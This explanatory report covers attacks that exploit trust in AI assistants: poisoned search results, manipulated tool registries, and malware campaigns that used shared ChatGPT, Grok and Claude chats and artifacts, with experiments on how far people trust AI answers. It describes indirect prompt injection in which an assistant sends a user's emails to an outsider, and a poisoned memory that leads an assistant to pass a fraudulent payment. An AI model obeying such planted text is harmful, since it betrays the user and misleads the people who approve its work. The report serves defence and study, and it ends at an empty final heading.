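# Attacks that exploit trust in AI assistants through search results, retrieved pages and tool choice

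## How assistants choose pages and tools, and where trust enters

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a product that uses a language model to answer questions. An agent is an assistant that also acts with little supervision, for example by searching, installing software, sending messages or buying things. Both depend on material from outside the model. An assistant should look up a bank's phone number before giving it out, and an agent has to use someone else's booking service to book a table. Engineers use the term retrieval for the step in which the system fetches pages, documents or tool descriptions for the model to read before it answers or acts.

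Retrieval gives attackers a way in that depends little on the assistant's defences. They put content where the assistant or its user will find it, and rely on people's trust in the assistant. In one campaign, shared AI chats led Mac users to install malware. In another case, a flaw in ClawHub, a public catalogue of add-ons for agents, made it possible to fake download counts.

### One web question

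Google's guide for website owners gives the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model first writes several related queries, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", and the system runs them all at once, which Google calls query fan-out. Google then picks pages using its ordinary search index and ranking, and the model reads them and writes an answer with links to the pages that support it.

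Other AI search engines, which search the web and return a written answer with links, work in much the same way. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) surveys ten of them, five commercial and five open-source, and describes three phases. In the first, the model works out what the user wants, decides whether to search, and usually rewrites the question; eight of the ten products clearly do this rewriting. In the second, the system fetches candidate pages from an outside search engine or its own database, re-ranks them by relevance, and drops the weak ones. In the third, the model condenses the remaining pages into one answer with references.

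The search engine and the assistant may belong to different companies. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might send the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" to a search partner, look at the results, and then send a narrower query to another provider. OpenAI names Bing as one recipient of such queries from workplace versions of ChatGPT. Saved memories can also shape the wording of a query. If a user who once mentioned being vegan asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for vegan restaurants.

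The search terms that determine which pages compete are often words the user never typed. Ranking, the ordering of retrieved results, mostly settles that competition before the model writes anything, because it determines which pages the model sees first or sees at all. Someone reading a finished answer leaves to the assistant most of the sorting they would do when scanning a list of links, though they can still open the sources. OpenAI recommends doing so because results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect".

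Search engine optimisation (SEO) means shaping pages so that search engines rank them higher. Much of it is legitimate, such as giving pages a clear structure and useful text, and making sure they load. "Black-hat" SEO breaks the search engines' rules. One example is a link farm, a network of low-quality sites that link to one another to look important. Another is cloaking, where a site shows one page to the search engine's crawler and a different one to human visitors. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the newer practice of shaping content so that AI search engines retrieve, cite or recommend it.

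How much GEO differs from SEO is disputed. In its guide, Google maintains that its AI answers use the same ranking and quality systems as the rest of its search, that many GEO "hacks" do nothing, and that mass-producing pages to match every fan-out query in order to manipulate results violates its spam policy. Google also has an interest in website owners believing this. It acknowledges in the same guide that AI answers can draw on blogs, videos and forum discussions. An attacker without a well-ranked site can therefore use someone else's if it hosts user-generated content, which is text the public can post or edit.

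### One tool request

A tool is an external function that an agent can call, such as a calendar or a payment service. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside data and functions. A skill is a downloadable package of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, connecting an MCP server adds tools, whereas a skill supplies a reusable workflow that runs through an existing tool. People and agents install both from public catalogues called registries.

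An agent with a handful of tools can read all their descriptions before every task, but this quickly stops working as tools are added. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example in which five connected services, including GitHub and Slack, add 58 tools, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the conversation begins. Choosing the wrong tool is among the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names. Claude's choices start to get worse at 30 to 50 tools, according to *Tool search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the feature built to address these problems. Developers therefore have the agent search for tools much as it would search for pages.

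In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues illustrate ordinary tool selection with a shopper who wants a New Year's gift under $80 with at least 4.5 stars. A retriever searches the tool library and returns three candidates: GiftTool, ProductSearch and ProductComparison. The model reads their names and descriptions. GiftTool is described as offering gift suggestions, ProductComparison as comparing options, and ProductSearch as filtering for specific needs, so the model picks ProductSearch.

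Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) describe the general form of tool selection in *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection*. For a user's intent u, the retriever gives every tool t in the pool a score s(u, t), computed from the tool's own name and description by similarity of meaning, overlap of words, or both. It keeps the N tools with the highest scores, where N is far smaller than the pool. The model chooses only from those N, so it can't pick the right tool if the retriever left it out. In Anthropic's version, the pool can hold 10,000 searchable tools, and the search returns five by default. It searches each tool's name, its description and the text explaining its arguments (the inputs it accepts).

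When a model reads a web page, it sees the content it will use, whereas a tool description is only a label for the tool. Yeon and colleagues stress that the agent cannot inspect a tool's code, and that anyone can publish a tool in an open pool with any label they like. The publisher therefore writes both the text that gets the tool found and the text that gets it chosen.

After the assistant chooses a tool, the tool runs with whatever access the user has given the agent. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* notes that agents act under real identities and permissions, and that a system can be "working as designed" while taking steps a person would probably not have approved. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) classes tools as arbitrary code execution, requires applications to get the user's explicit consent before running one, and tells developers to distrust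 a tool's description of its behaviour unless it comes from a trusted server. But the protocol cannot enforce these rules, so enforcement is left to whoever builds the application.

A tool's description can even affect whether an application asks the user before running it. A post on the project's blog discusses tools that carry a tag describing their own effects (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An application might automatically approve a tool that a trusted server marks as read-only, and ask for confirmation if the tag warns of destructive changes. This seems a sensible way to spare people repeated pop-ups, but it relies heavily on the server being trustworthy.

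### Two kinds of trust

People trust an assistant's words because they are fluent and usually right, and because the assistant appears to have done the checking. They also trust its web address. People have learned to look at a link's domain before they click, and a page on a well-known assistant's own site passes that test no matter who caused its text to appear.

An agent "trusts" a registry in a looser sense. Its design can treat a high rank, a large download count or a confident description as evidence of quality, even if the program holds no attitude towards the registry. These signals are reasonable, and people use them too. Relying on them carried little risk while a person looked at the result before anything happened, but an agent may act without that check.

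Often an assistant repeats a page's claim because the page ranks highly, and the reader then believes the claim because it came from the assistant. The claim seems more credible at each step, although nobody has checked it.

### Jailbreaks, exploits and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its own rules, for example by giving instructions it would normally refuse to give. A software exploit uses a bug to make a program do something its code should not allow. Exploiting trust requires neither. The security company Snyk writes that exploiting human trust "doesn't rely on breaking models, bypassing authentication, or subverting tools". In Snyk's training scenario, an employee called Maya comes to trust a system's confident explanations over her own checks. Every step follows policy, and a human approves every action. These categories can overlap. The ClawHub case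 involved a software flaw, but the flaw mattered because it could give a skill popularity it had not earned.

Prompt injection overlaps more seriously with these attacks. It is text in outside material that a model obeys as an instruction, although its user never gave it. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) calls this the indirect form, to separate it from a direct attempt to override the developer's instructions through the model's input. In one of the book's examples, a user asks an assistant to summarise an email thread that contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant sends earlier messages and attachments to an outsider. The model treated data as a command without anyone believing anything false.

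A page can mislead an assistant without containing any instructions, for example by listing a false phone number. The model repeats the number because a summary of the page should include it, and a filter that looks for hidden commands would miss it. Like an attack that uses hidden instructions, this one needs retrieval to bring in the planted text. A single text can serve both attacks. Yeon and colleagues note that a tool description may misrepresent what the tool does or carry concealed instructions. Shi and colleagues use "prompt injection" for the whole process of publishing a tool so that agents will retrieve and select it, which stretches the term to cover a good deal of plain persuasion.

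### How OWASP words it

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a community, led by a nonprofit foundation, whose Top 10 lists are a common baseline in security work. OWASP (2026) updated its list for language-model applications in August, with prompt injection in first place. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection ranked first for the third year running, despite relatively few recorded incidents.

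A separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, includes an entry called Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09). Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, summarized it at the launch: "Confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions". They attached named incidents to six of the ten entries, but not to this one. A chart that Sotiropoulos showed the following month, still marked as a release candidate, describes attackers exploiting "user over-trust in agent outputs" through deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations to obtain unsafe or fraudulent approvals. Microsoft, whose staff helped review the list, refers to "user trust and authority bias" and includes extracting sensitive information among the attackers' aims.

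In Sotiropoulos's example, a poisoned entry in an assistant's memory influences its check of a fraudulent supplier payment. The assistant reports that the payment meets policy, and a finance worker approves it.

All these wordings describe a person who trusts too much, usually while approving something an agent proposes. That fits the finance worker well, but it fits less well someone who reads an answer and then dials a number or installs a program without any agent asking for approval. The agent's own reliance on labels and rankings is covered chiefly under ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, which includes poisoned or impersonated tools and, in Microsoft's paraphrase, compromised registries. Even ASI04 is an awkward fit for a harmful skill that reaches the top of an uncompromised registry through flattering text, because nobody has tampered with what its publisher wrote.

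### Reach, acceptance, action

Whatever the category, an attack of this sort has to get through three steps. Reach means that the planted content arrives in front of whoever decides: in the answer a person reads, or on the short list an agent chooses from. Acceptance means that the person believes it or the agent selects it. Action means that someone or something then does the harmful thing. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it:

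P(harm) = P(reach) × P(acceptance, given reach) × P(action, given reach and acceptance)

In an invented example, 100,000 people ask an assistant in one month how to repair a certain printer, and an attacker has planted a page that offers a fake driver. The page gets into 2% of the answers. Half of the people who see it believe it, and one in ten of those installs the file. The fraction of people who install it is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the attack infects 100 computers.

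| Invented figures | See the advice | Believe it | Install the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Reach halved, to 1% | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Acceptance halved, to 25% | 2,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Action halved, to 5% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50 |

Because the three numbers multiply, halving any one of them halves the harm if the other two stay the same, but the effort required may differ greatly. In this example, halving reach means removing the page from one answer in a hundred, while halving acceptance means changing the minds of a quarter of the people who see it.

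The proviso can also fail. Suppose a spam filter catches the clumsier half of the planted answers. The rest are more convincing, so acceptance among the people who still see them rises from 50% to 80%. The harm then falls from 100 computers to 80, rather than to the 50 that the simple sum gives.

With agents, the factor that can change most is the last one, the probability that acceptance leads to action. If an agent may install whatever it selects, it acts on what it accepts almost automatically. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 1, with the other invented figures unchanged, gives 1,000 infections. A confirmation prompt is supposed to keep that number down, but in Claude Code's auto mode a classifier decides most permission prompts in the user's place. When a person does decide, they may have little to go on beyond the agent's own description of what it is about to install.

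## What experiments show about people's trust in AI answers

An attack that exploits trust in an AI assistant works only if people believe the assistant and don't check its answers. Experiments partly support this. They measure three things that are easy to confuse: how much people say they trust an answer, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. Someone can report low trust in AI on a questionnaire and still follow its advice without opening a source. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly sorts earlier studies into scepticism, verification and reliance.

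### Stated trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 4,927 American adults, run in March and April 2024. Each participant read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. Everyone saw the same wording, taken from Google's AI answers. One group was told that generative AI had written the text. Another group saw it in the format of an ordinary Google snippet and was told that AI had not written it. Participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and said whether they would share it with a friend. Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into one score on a seven-point scale.

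People trusted the AI-labelled answers slightly less, by 0.04 points, but this difference may be due to chance. When Li and Aral reshuffled the groups at random, such a gap appeared more than a quarter of the time. Willingness to share fell by 0.14 points, a drop that is less likely to be due to chance. The AI label therefore seems to lower trust in an answer only slightly, if at all, but nothing here suggests that people believe AI more than ordinary search results.

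Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* describes a pilot study of trust in security advice. Participants read safe and unsafe advice on matters such as software updates, and the researchers attributed it either to an AI system or to a cybersecurity adviser. Early findings show that people trusted the same advice less when it was attributed to AI.

So average trust may well be lower than the attacks seem to imply. But participants in these experiments were told who wrote the answer, and real products may not make this as clear. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) notes that Google's AI answers reach more than two billion users "who may not realize" that AI wrote them. Li and Aral also collected their data when 32% of their participants had never used an AI search engine. Frequent users trusted the answers more, and *The Rise of AI Search* (2026)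 documents how quickly such answers spread between 2024 and 2025.

Low stated trust in AI doesn't always protect people from being swayed by it. In a study of everyday moral dilemmas, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI, but AI advice persuaded them just as much.

### Links and signs of doubt

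Li and Aral showed another group the AI answers with clickable references, which raised trust by 0.09 points. For seven of the nine questions, they also tested a version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Participants trusted these answers about as much as those with good links; the difference was 0.02 points and not statistically significant. Participants spent about six seconds longer on each page when it had links, but Li and Aral found no evidence that participants noticed the bad ones.

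The effect of links was small, and it was clear for only three of the nine topics. Each altered answer also had only one bad link, so the experiment didn't test how people would react if every link were false. An attacker's page may be harder to catch than these links were, because it can load properly and contain exactly the claim that the assistant repeated. A reader who follows the link then finds what looks like confirmation.

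Links can help when the evidence behind them is sound and easy to inspect. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a window showing the analysis behind a chatbot's claim about a dataset. Compared with no explanation, these citations tended to make participants rate correct claims as more accurate and appeared to make them rate incorrect claims as less accurate. But these citations showed the analysis itself, whereas a link to a web page shows only that someone else has written the same thing.

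Signs of doubt have less predictable effects. Li and Aral highlighted some passages in green, where Google had found similar content elsewhere, and others in orange, where it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Trust was 0.34 points lower when people saw only orange than when they saw both colours. A short explanation of how AI search works, with its strengths and weaknesses, made no difference on average.

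Lower trust may not make people better at spotting errors. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often. A more structured display left agreement unchanged but led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They may have treated the AI's account of its own uncertainty as a substitute for checking. These results are hard to reconcile with earlier trials summarised in *PaperTrail* (2026), in which word-level cues reduced over-reliance, though they often slowed people down. *PaperTrail* also reports that simple disclaimers can work if they stay on the screen.

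### How often people check

The best evidence on how often people check AI answers in everyday use comes from browsing records. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* covers 900 American adults who let researchers log their browsing in March 2025. Of their 68,879 distinct Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits when there was a summary and 16% when there wasn't.

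The 1% figure is probably slightly too low. Pew reran the searches in April, when some summaries may have cited different pages, and it recorded only the first three sources in each. But the error would have to be very large for the true figure to show that people habitually check sources.

It is less clear whether the figure reflects belief in the summaries. Many searches are too trivial to check, and someone who doubts a summary can search again without clicking its links. Most people didn't click results on pages without a summary either. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, allowing for the length and form of each query and for individual habits. The gap in clicking remained, but they stress that observational data can't show that the summaries caused it.

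People using chatbots in a study click on references more, though still not often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several systems and found hover and click rates below 25% on all of them. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking one. Satisfaction stayed high, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

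In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Half of the answers each person saw were wrong. Participants could click a button to open a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. Eighty-two people consulted non-AI websites on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited were ones the chatbot had linked to, so counting clicks on an assistant's links can miss most of the checking people do.

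Whether the chatbot was right had no measurable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. Their general attitude mattered far more, with those who trusted chatbots checking less. The sample may be unusual, since most people who started the survey dropped out after learning about the extension.

People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants had anchored on the chatbot's answer and accepted the first source that agreed with it. The study's design may also explain the result. For each wrong answer, the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in the search results, so a quick search could easily turn up the same mistake. An attacker who plants one claim on several sites deliberately creates a similar situation. People who consulted a second AI tool were more accurate overall, but the difference was clear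 only on questions where the first chatbot was already right.

### Following wrong advice

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested whether people follow bad advice from an AI assistant. Participants worked on seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant either correct or confidently wrong on each puzzle.

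In the first of the three experiments, people with access to the assistant consulted it on about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answer was the intuitive one and many people would have given it anyway. Comparing accuracy with and without the assistant is a better guide. Participants without it got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 percentage points lower than without it. Access also raised participants' average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

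In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer were roughly twice as high when the chatbot used emojis and friendly phrases as when its tone was neutral. The chatbot's tone had no significant effect on accuracy.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants could answer or decline questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose a model that nearly always got these questions wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%.

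Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback makes them more careful, up to a point. Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, and people following advice at home may not get feedback until it is too late.

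Marcoccia and colleagues tested money separately. Participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In one experiment with 843 people, a reminder of these stakes came before every question:

| | Declined to answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
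| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

With money at stake, people asked the AI for help on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3. They answered more accurately than AI users with no money at stake, but less accurately than people without AI. In another experiment, the advice appeared unasked, as it does at the top of a search page. People declined to answer only 1% of the time when nothing was at stake and 7% when money was. The incentive helped, but people were still less cautious than those without AI.

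There is less evidence on what people do with AI advice in their own lives. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) describe a trial with 2,302 people in the UK in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter, such as their health, with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. This is closer to a measure of behaviour than quiz answers are, but it is self-reported, and the trial did not involve an attacker.

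### From volunteers to victims

None of these experiments measured whether people would install a program or call a number because an assistant told them to, so the results are better evidence about whether people accept an assistant's answers than about whether they act on them. Many people who would write down a wrong answer about a film might stop before handing over a password.

The penalty for an error was also only 10 cents, and people might be far more careful if their savings were at risk. But Marcoccia and colleagues told participants what an error would cost, whereas someone looking up how to fix a printer may not realise they have anything to lose.

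Victims may also be in a hurry. Shaw and Nave tested a 30-second limit on puzzles and found no reliable evidence that it changed how selectively people followed advice. Participants adopted wrong answers 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it. But a time limit on a puzzle does not closely reproduce the pressure of being locked out of a bank account.

The experiments may underestimate some risks. Their assistants were wrong at least half the time, which gave participants a chance to grow suspicious. A user whose assistant has been right for months gets no such warning before it repeats a planted answer. The researchers also varied little besides the answer and its presentation, while someone who opens a malicious shared chat may trust it partly because of the assistant's web address.

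An average also reveals little about who is most at risk. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with more general trust in AI were more likely to follow wrong advice, but the experiments don't show whether the same people fall for real scams. Incident reports, by contrast, usually begin with people who acted on an answer and seldom count those who saw the same answer and ignored it.

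## Shared AI chats that led Mac users to install malware

The first case came to light on December 5, 2025, when the security company Huntress investigated an alert about Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS) on an infected Mac. AMOS is an infostealer, malware that collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to an attacker. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the analysts traced the infection to a Google search and a page on chatgpt.com, rather than the phishing email or doctored installer they had expected.

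The user had searched for "Clear disk space on macOS". Links to two conversations appeared near the top of the results, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok, xAI's assistant. The user opened the ChatGPT page, which gave polite, numbered steps for freeing up space. One step was to paste a command into Terminal, the Mac program that runs typed instructions. The command installed AMOS, which captured the user's password, took full control of the machine and targeted saved logins and cryptocurrency wallets.

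The page was on OpenAI's site because an attacker had published a ChatGPT conversation there. ChatGPT and Grok both let users share a conversation at a public link. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) describes a parallel campaign, in which attackers presented a shared ChatGPT conversation as an installation guide for OpenAI's Atlas browser. They got ChatGPT to write the guide, then removed the earlier part of the conversation so that visitors saw only the finished instructions.

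The victim in the Huntress case never asked ChatGPT anything, but read text that an attacker had arranged to look like an answer to someone else. Asking ChatGPT might have helped, because when Kaspersky gave it the fake Atlas instructions, it replied that following them was unsafe. Experiments on how people treat an assistant's own answers apply only partly here, because the attacker used the assistant's appearance and web address without its judgement of whether the instructions were safe.

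The Grok conversation had the same formatting and almost the same instructions. Huntress also found the planted chats under other wordings of the question, such as "free up storage on Mac". Huntress describes one victim and does not estimate how many others there were.

### Five layers of trust

Huntress explains the attack's success by five kinds of trust that it exploited together:

- **Search engine.** People assume that Google has vetted the results it puts at the top.
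- **Platform.** The links led to chatgpt.com and grok.com, which people already rely on for technical help.
- **Format.** The page looked like any other ChatGPT conversation, because it was one.
- **Content.** The advice was plausible, since people do use Terminal to maintain a Mac.
- **Habit.** Many users routinely copy commands from Apple's support forums, Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers) and AI chats.

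This is an interpretation of one incident, and Huntress did not measure how much each kind of trust contributed. Still, the list fits the three steps of reach, acceptance and action. The search engine brought the advice to users. The platform, format and content made it believable, and habit made it easy to act on.

Trust in the platform is probably the hardest of the five to correct, because checking a link's domain is still good advice against lookalike sites. Criminals had already evaded that check by using other services that host user-generated content. Kaspersky lists malicious files in Dropbox and phishing pages in Google Docs. Most people know that anyone can write a Google Doc, but a shared chat is in ChatGPT's prose and on ChatGPT's site, so it seems to come from ChatGPT.

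The attack triggered none of the usual warnings. It used no email, so spam filters had nothing to scan. The shared chat was on a genuine domain with a valid certificate, so the browser showed no warning. Gatekeeper, the macOS feature that checks newly downloaded apps and warns about unknown ones, does not inspect commands that a user runs in Terminal. The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025) adds that a file fetched by such a command lacks the marker macOS normally attaches to downloads, so the system does not quarantine it.

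The author at The Eclectic Light Company followed the instructions on a virtual Mac and noticed several warning signs, so Huntress's conclusion that there were "no red flags" goes a little too far. Part of the command was scrambled to hide what it did. The password request was worded wrongly, and the password appeared on the screen as the author typed it, which doesn't happen with a real Terminal prompt. An experienced Mac user might have stopped there, but someone searching for how to clear disk space may never have opened Terminal before and wouldn't have known what a normal prompt looks like.

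### Paid ads or manipulated rankings

Accounts of the December case differ on how the chats reached the top of Google's results. Huntress says the attackers poisoned the search results by using black-hat SEO to raise the pages' ranking. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface*, a review from August 2026, repeats this explanation. It is possible in principle, since search engines can index a shared chat like any other public page. Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) gives two possible methods, paying for a sponsored result or using SEO.

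The evidence suggests that the links to the shared chats were ads. Huntress reports that both links appeared above the organic (unpaid) results. When The Eclectic Light Company repeated the search, the ChatGPT link was the top sponsored result. The malicious ads disappeared while the author was preparing the article. AppleInsider's *Latest macOS malware uses trusted search AI to dupe users* also describes both links as sponsored.

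Two statements in IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* (2025) strongly suggest that the disk-space search result was a paid ad. Jonathan Semon, who co-wrote Huntress's original report, told the outlet that the customer had found a sponsored result. Google said that it had suspended the advertising accounts "linked to these campaigns". Kaspersky also found paid ads leading to the Atlas guide, but this is weaker evidence about the disk-space search because the guide was a separate lure.

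Some of the chats may also have ranked well without payment, but Huntress gives no direct evidence of this. Its strongest sign of manipulated rankings was that the chats appeared for several versions of the question, but an advertiser can get the same result by bidding on several related phrases.

What can stop the attackers depends on whether they manipulated the search ranking or bought an ad. Manipulating a ranking usually takes time, and the search engine has to fix it by changing how it judges pages. An ad can put a new page at the top of the results as soon as it starts running, but it needs an advertiser's account, which Google can review and suspend, and it carries a label that a careful user can notice.

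### Claude chats and fake outages in 2026

Attackers soon applied the method to Anthropic's assistant, Claude. In February 2026, Anvilogic's *MacSync Infostealer via ClickFix & Claude Artifact Abuse* (2026) described a campaign that used compromised Google Ads accounts and a public Claude artifact to spread MacSync, another infostealer for Macs. An artifact is a document or small app that Claude makes and a user can publish. The security group Moonlock Lab identified more than 15,600 people exposed to the campaign's two variants, but that figure doesn't show how many were infected.

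By May, attackers were also using shared Claude chats. According to Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026), the security engineer Berk Albayrak reported on May 10 that a Google ad aimed at people looking for the Claude app led to a chat disguised as an Apple Support guide. The news site BleepingComputer found a second such chat the same day. Unlike the users in the disk-space case, these users wanted to install an AI product, so they expected to find a page on that product's own website.

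Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* describes one operation that made this change. From April 8 to May 5, the operation's ads led to fake download pages on GitLab Pages, a free web-hosting service. On May 6 the operators began sending people to shared chats on claude.ai, and from May 21 to June 14 all the activity Trend Micro observed was on claude.ai. About two-thirds of the recorded traffic came from the Asia-Pacific region, including 30.5% from Taiwan.

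Trend Micro calls these visitors victims, but it counted visits to the pages and doesn't report how many people ran the command. Traffic fell after the campaign moved to a trusted domain. Trend Micro recorded 1,899 visits in the four weeks before the move, or about 68 a day, and then 631 over 34 days of activity, or about 19 a day, nearly all of them to claude.ai. The operators may have bought fewer ads, or Google may have blocked more of them. If the move helped the attackers, it probably did so by getting past security filters and persuading a larger share of visitors, but visit counts don't measure either effect.

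The operators also spread their traffic across many chats and ads. Trend Micro found at least 61 different shared chats in the final wave, along with 33 new Google ad campaigns. The busiest shared chat it tracked drew only 55 visits. Removing any one page or ad would therefore have had little effect on the attackers.

*LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026), a report for the company Push Security, describes another variant of the attack, in which a page on chatgpt.com showed a fake notice from OpenAI instead of a conversation. The notice said that the website was unavailable because of high traffic and offered a desktop app. The attacker had written a small web page and published it through ChatGPT's feature for displaying code. People arrived through ads after searching for "chatgpt" or misspellings of it. The download button took them to an imitation of OpenAI's download page on another site, which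 showed automated security scanners a harmless company website. Push also found shared Claude chats being used against its customers, and Maharaj suspects that a single campaign was trying out different platforms, or at least that the attackers shared a playbook.

Push published its findings on May 29, and wider warnings followed in June. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), a notice from Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity service, lists malicious downloads for Windows and macOS. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* stresses that nobody had breached OpenAI. The fake outage let attackers drop the instruction to paste a command, which Maharaj considers the most obvious warning sign in the earlier attacks. A request to download an app is more familiar, but operating systems apply checks to downloaded files that the pasted commands had avoided.

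In July, an artifact on claude.ai imitated the download page for Claude's desktop app. The campaign reached people through Bing and installed a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Huntress traced attacks on more than 29 organisations to the campaign. The artifact was gone by July 22, after Huntress reported it to Anthropic, but incidents involving the same outside download site continued into August.

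Attackers also kept using shared chats. That same month, a Huntress customer searched Google for how to install Claude on a Mac, clicked an ad and followed instructions in a shared chat that installed MacSync. According to Huntress' *How a Google Search for Claude Led to MacSync*, the customer shut the computer down when something seemed wrong.

Later reports describe the same kind of ads leading to fake pages instead of shared chats. In August, TechRadar's *Some Mac users think they're installing OpenAI Codex* reported that criminals were spreading AMOS through stolen Google Ads accounts and fake pages for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on Google's free website builder. In November, ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026) covered research by Cato Networks on similar ads that led to fake installer pages. One ad for Claude Code ran under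 the name of a nutrition company. Attackers would evidently still have other routes if they could no longer use shared chats.

### What the companies did

Besides the suspensions in December, Google in 2026 removed a malicious ad aimed at people looking for Claude plugins and suspended the account behind it. 404 Media's *A Top Google Search Result for Claude Plugins Was Planted by Hackers* quotes Google's claim that it catches the vast majority of such ads before they run. Even if that is true, enough got through to sustain a year of campaigns. Suspension is also a weaker penalty when the account is stolen, because the attacker loses only access to someone else's account.

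Semon sent Huntress's findings to OpenAI and xAI as well as Google. OpenAI didn't respond to IT Brew, and xAI replied only "Legacy Media Lies." Neither company told IT Brew whether it had taken the December chats down.

Anthropic's response is better documented. After Trend Micro contacted it, Anthropic banned the accounts responsible, disabled the malicious chats and said it was adding further protections to the sharing feature, though Trend Micro does not specify what they are. Huntress estimates that such pages may stay up for only hours or days, but Moonlock found malicious Claude chats still online on May 15, five days after the first public report and after the ads had stopped.

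Semon proposed that shared chats carry a notice advising visitors not to run commands or download anything. The pages in these cases showed some signs of where they came from, but had no warning as direct as this.

| Page | Sign that a user had made it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT shared chat, late 2025 | A line describing it as a conversation between ChatGPT and "anonymous" |
| Fake outage notice on chatgpt.com, May 2026 | "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT" buttons |
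| Claude artifact, July 2026 | "Content is user-generated and unverified" |
| Claude shared chat, July 2026 | A banner describing it as a chat between Claude and "Apple Support" |

The artifact had the clearest label, yet the campaign still reached dozens of organisations. The banner on the shared Claude chat was worse than showing no name. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide can be used to empty*, the attacker had chosen "Apple Support" as a display name, and Anthropic's safety banner presented it as fact. Moonlock had pointed out in May that Claude accounts could use that name without an identity check.

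These labels show who made the page, but visitors still have to work out that this makes the instructions dangerous. Apple has since added a warning closer to the harmful step. Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude search results lure Mac users into ClickFix attack* (2026) notes that macOS 26.4 and later can warn people about attacks that rely on pasted commands.

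## Fake support numbers planted for AI search

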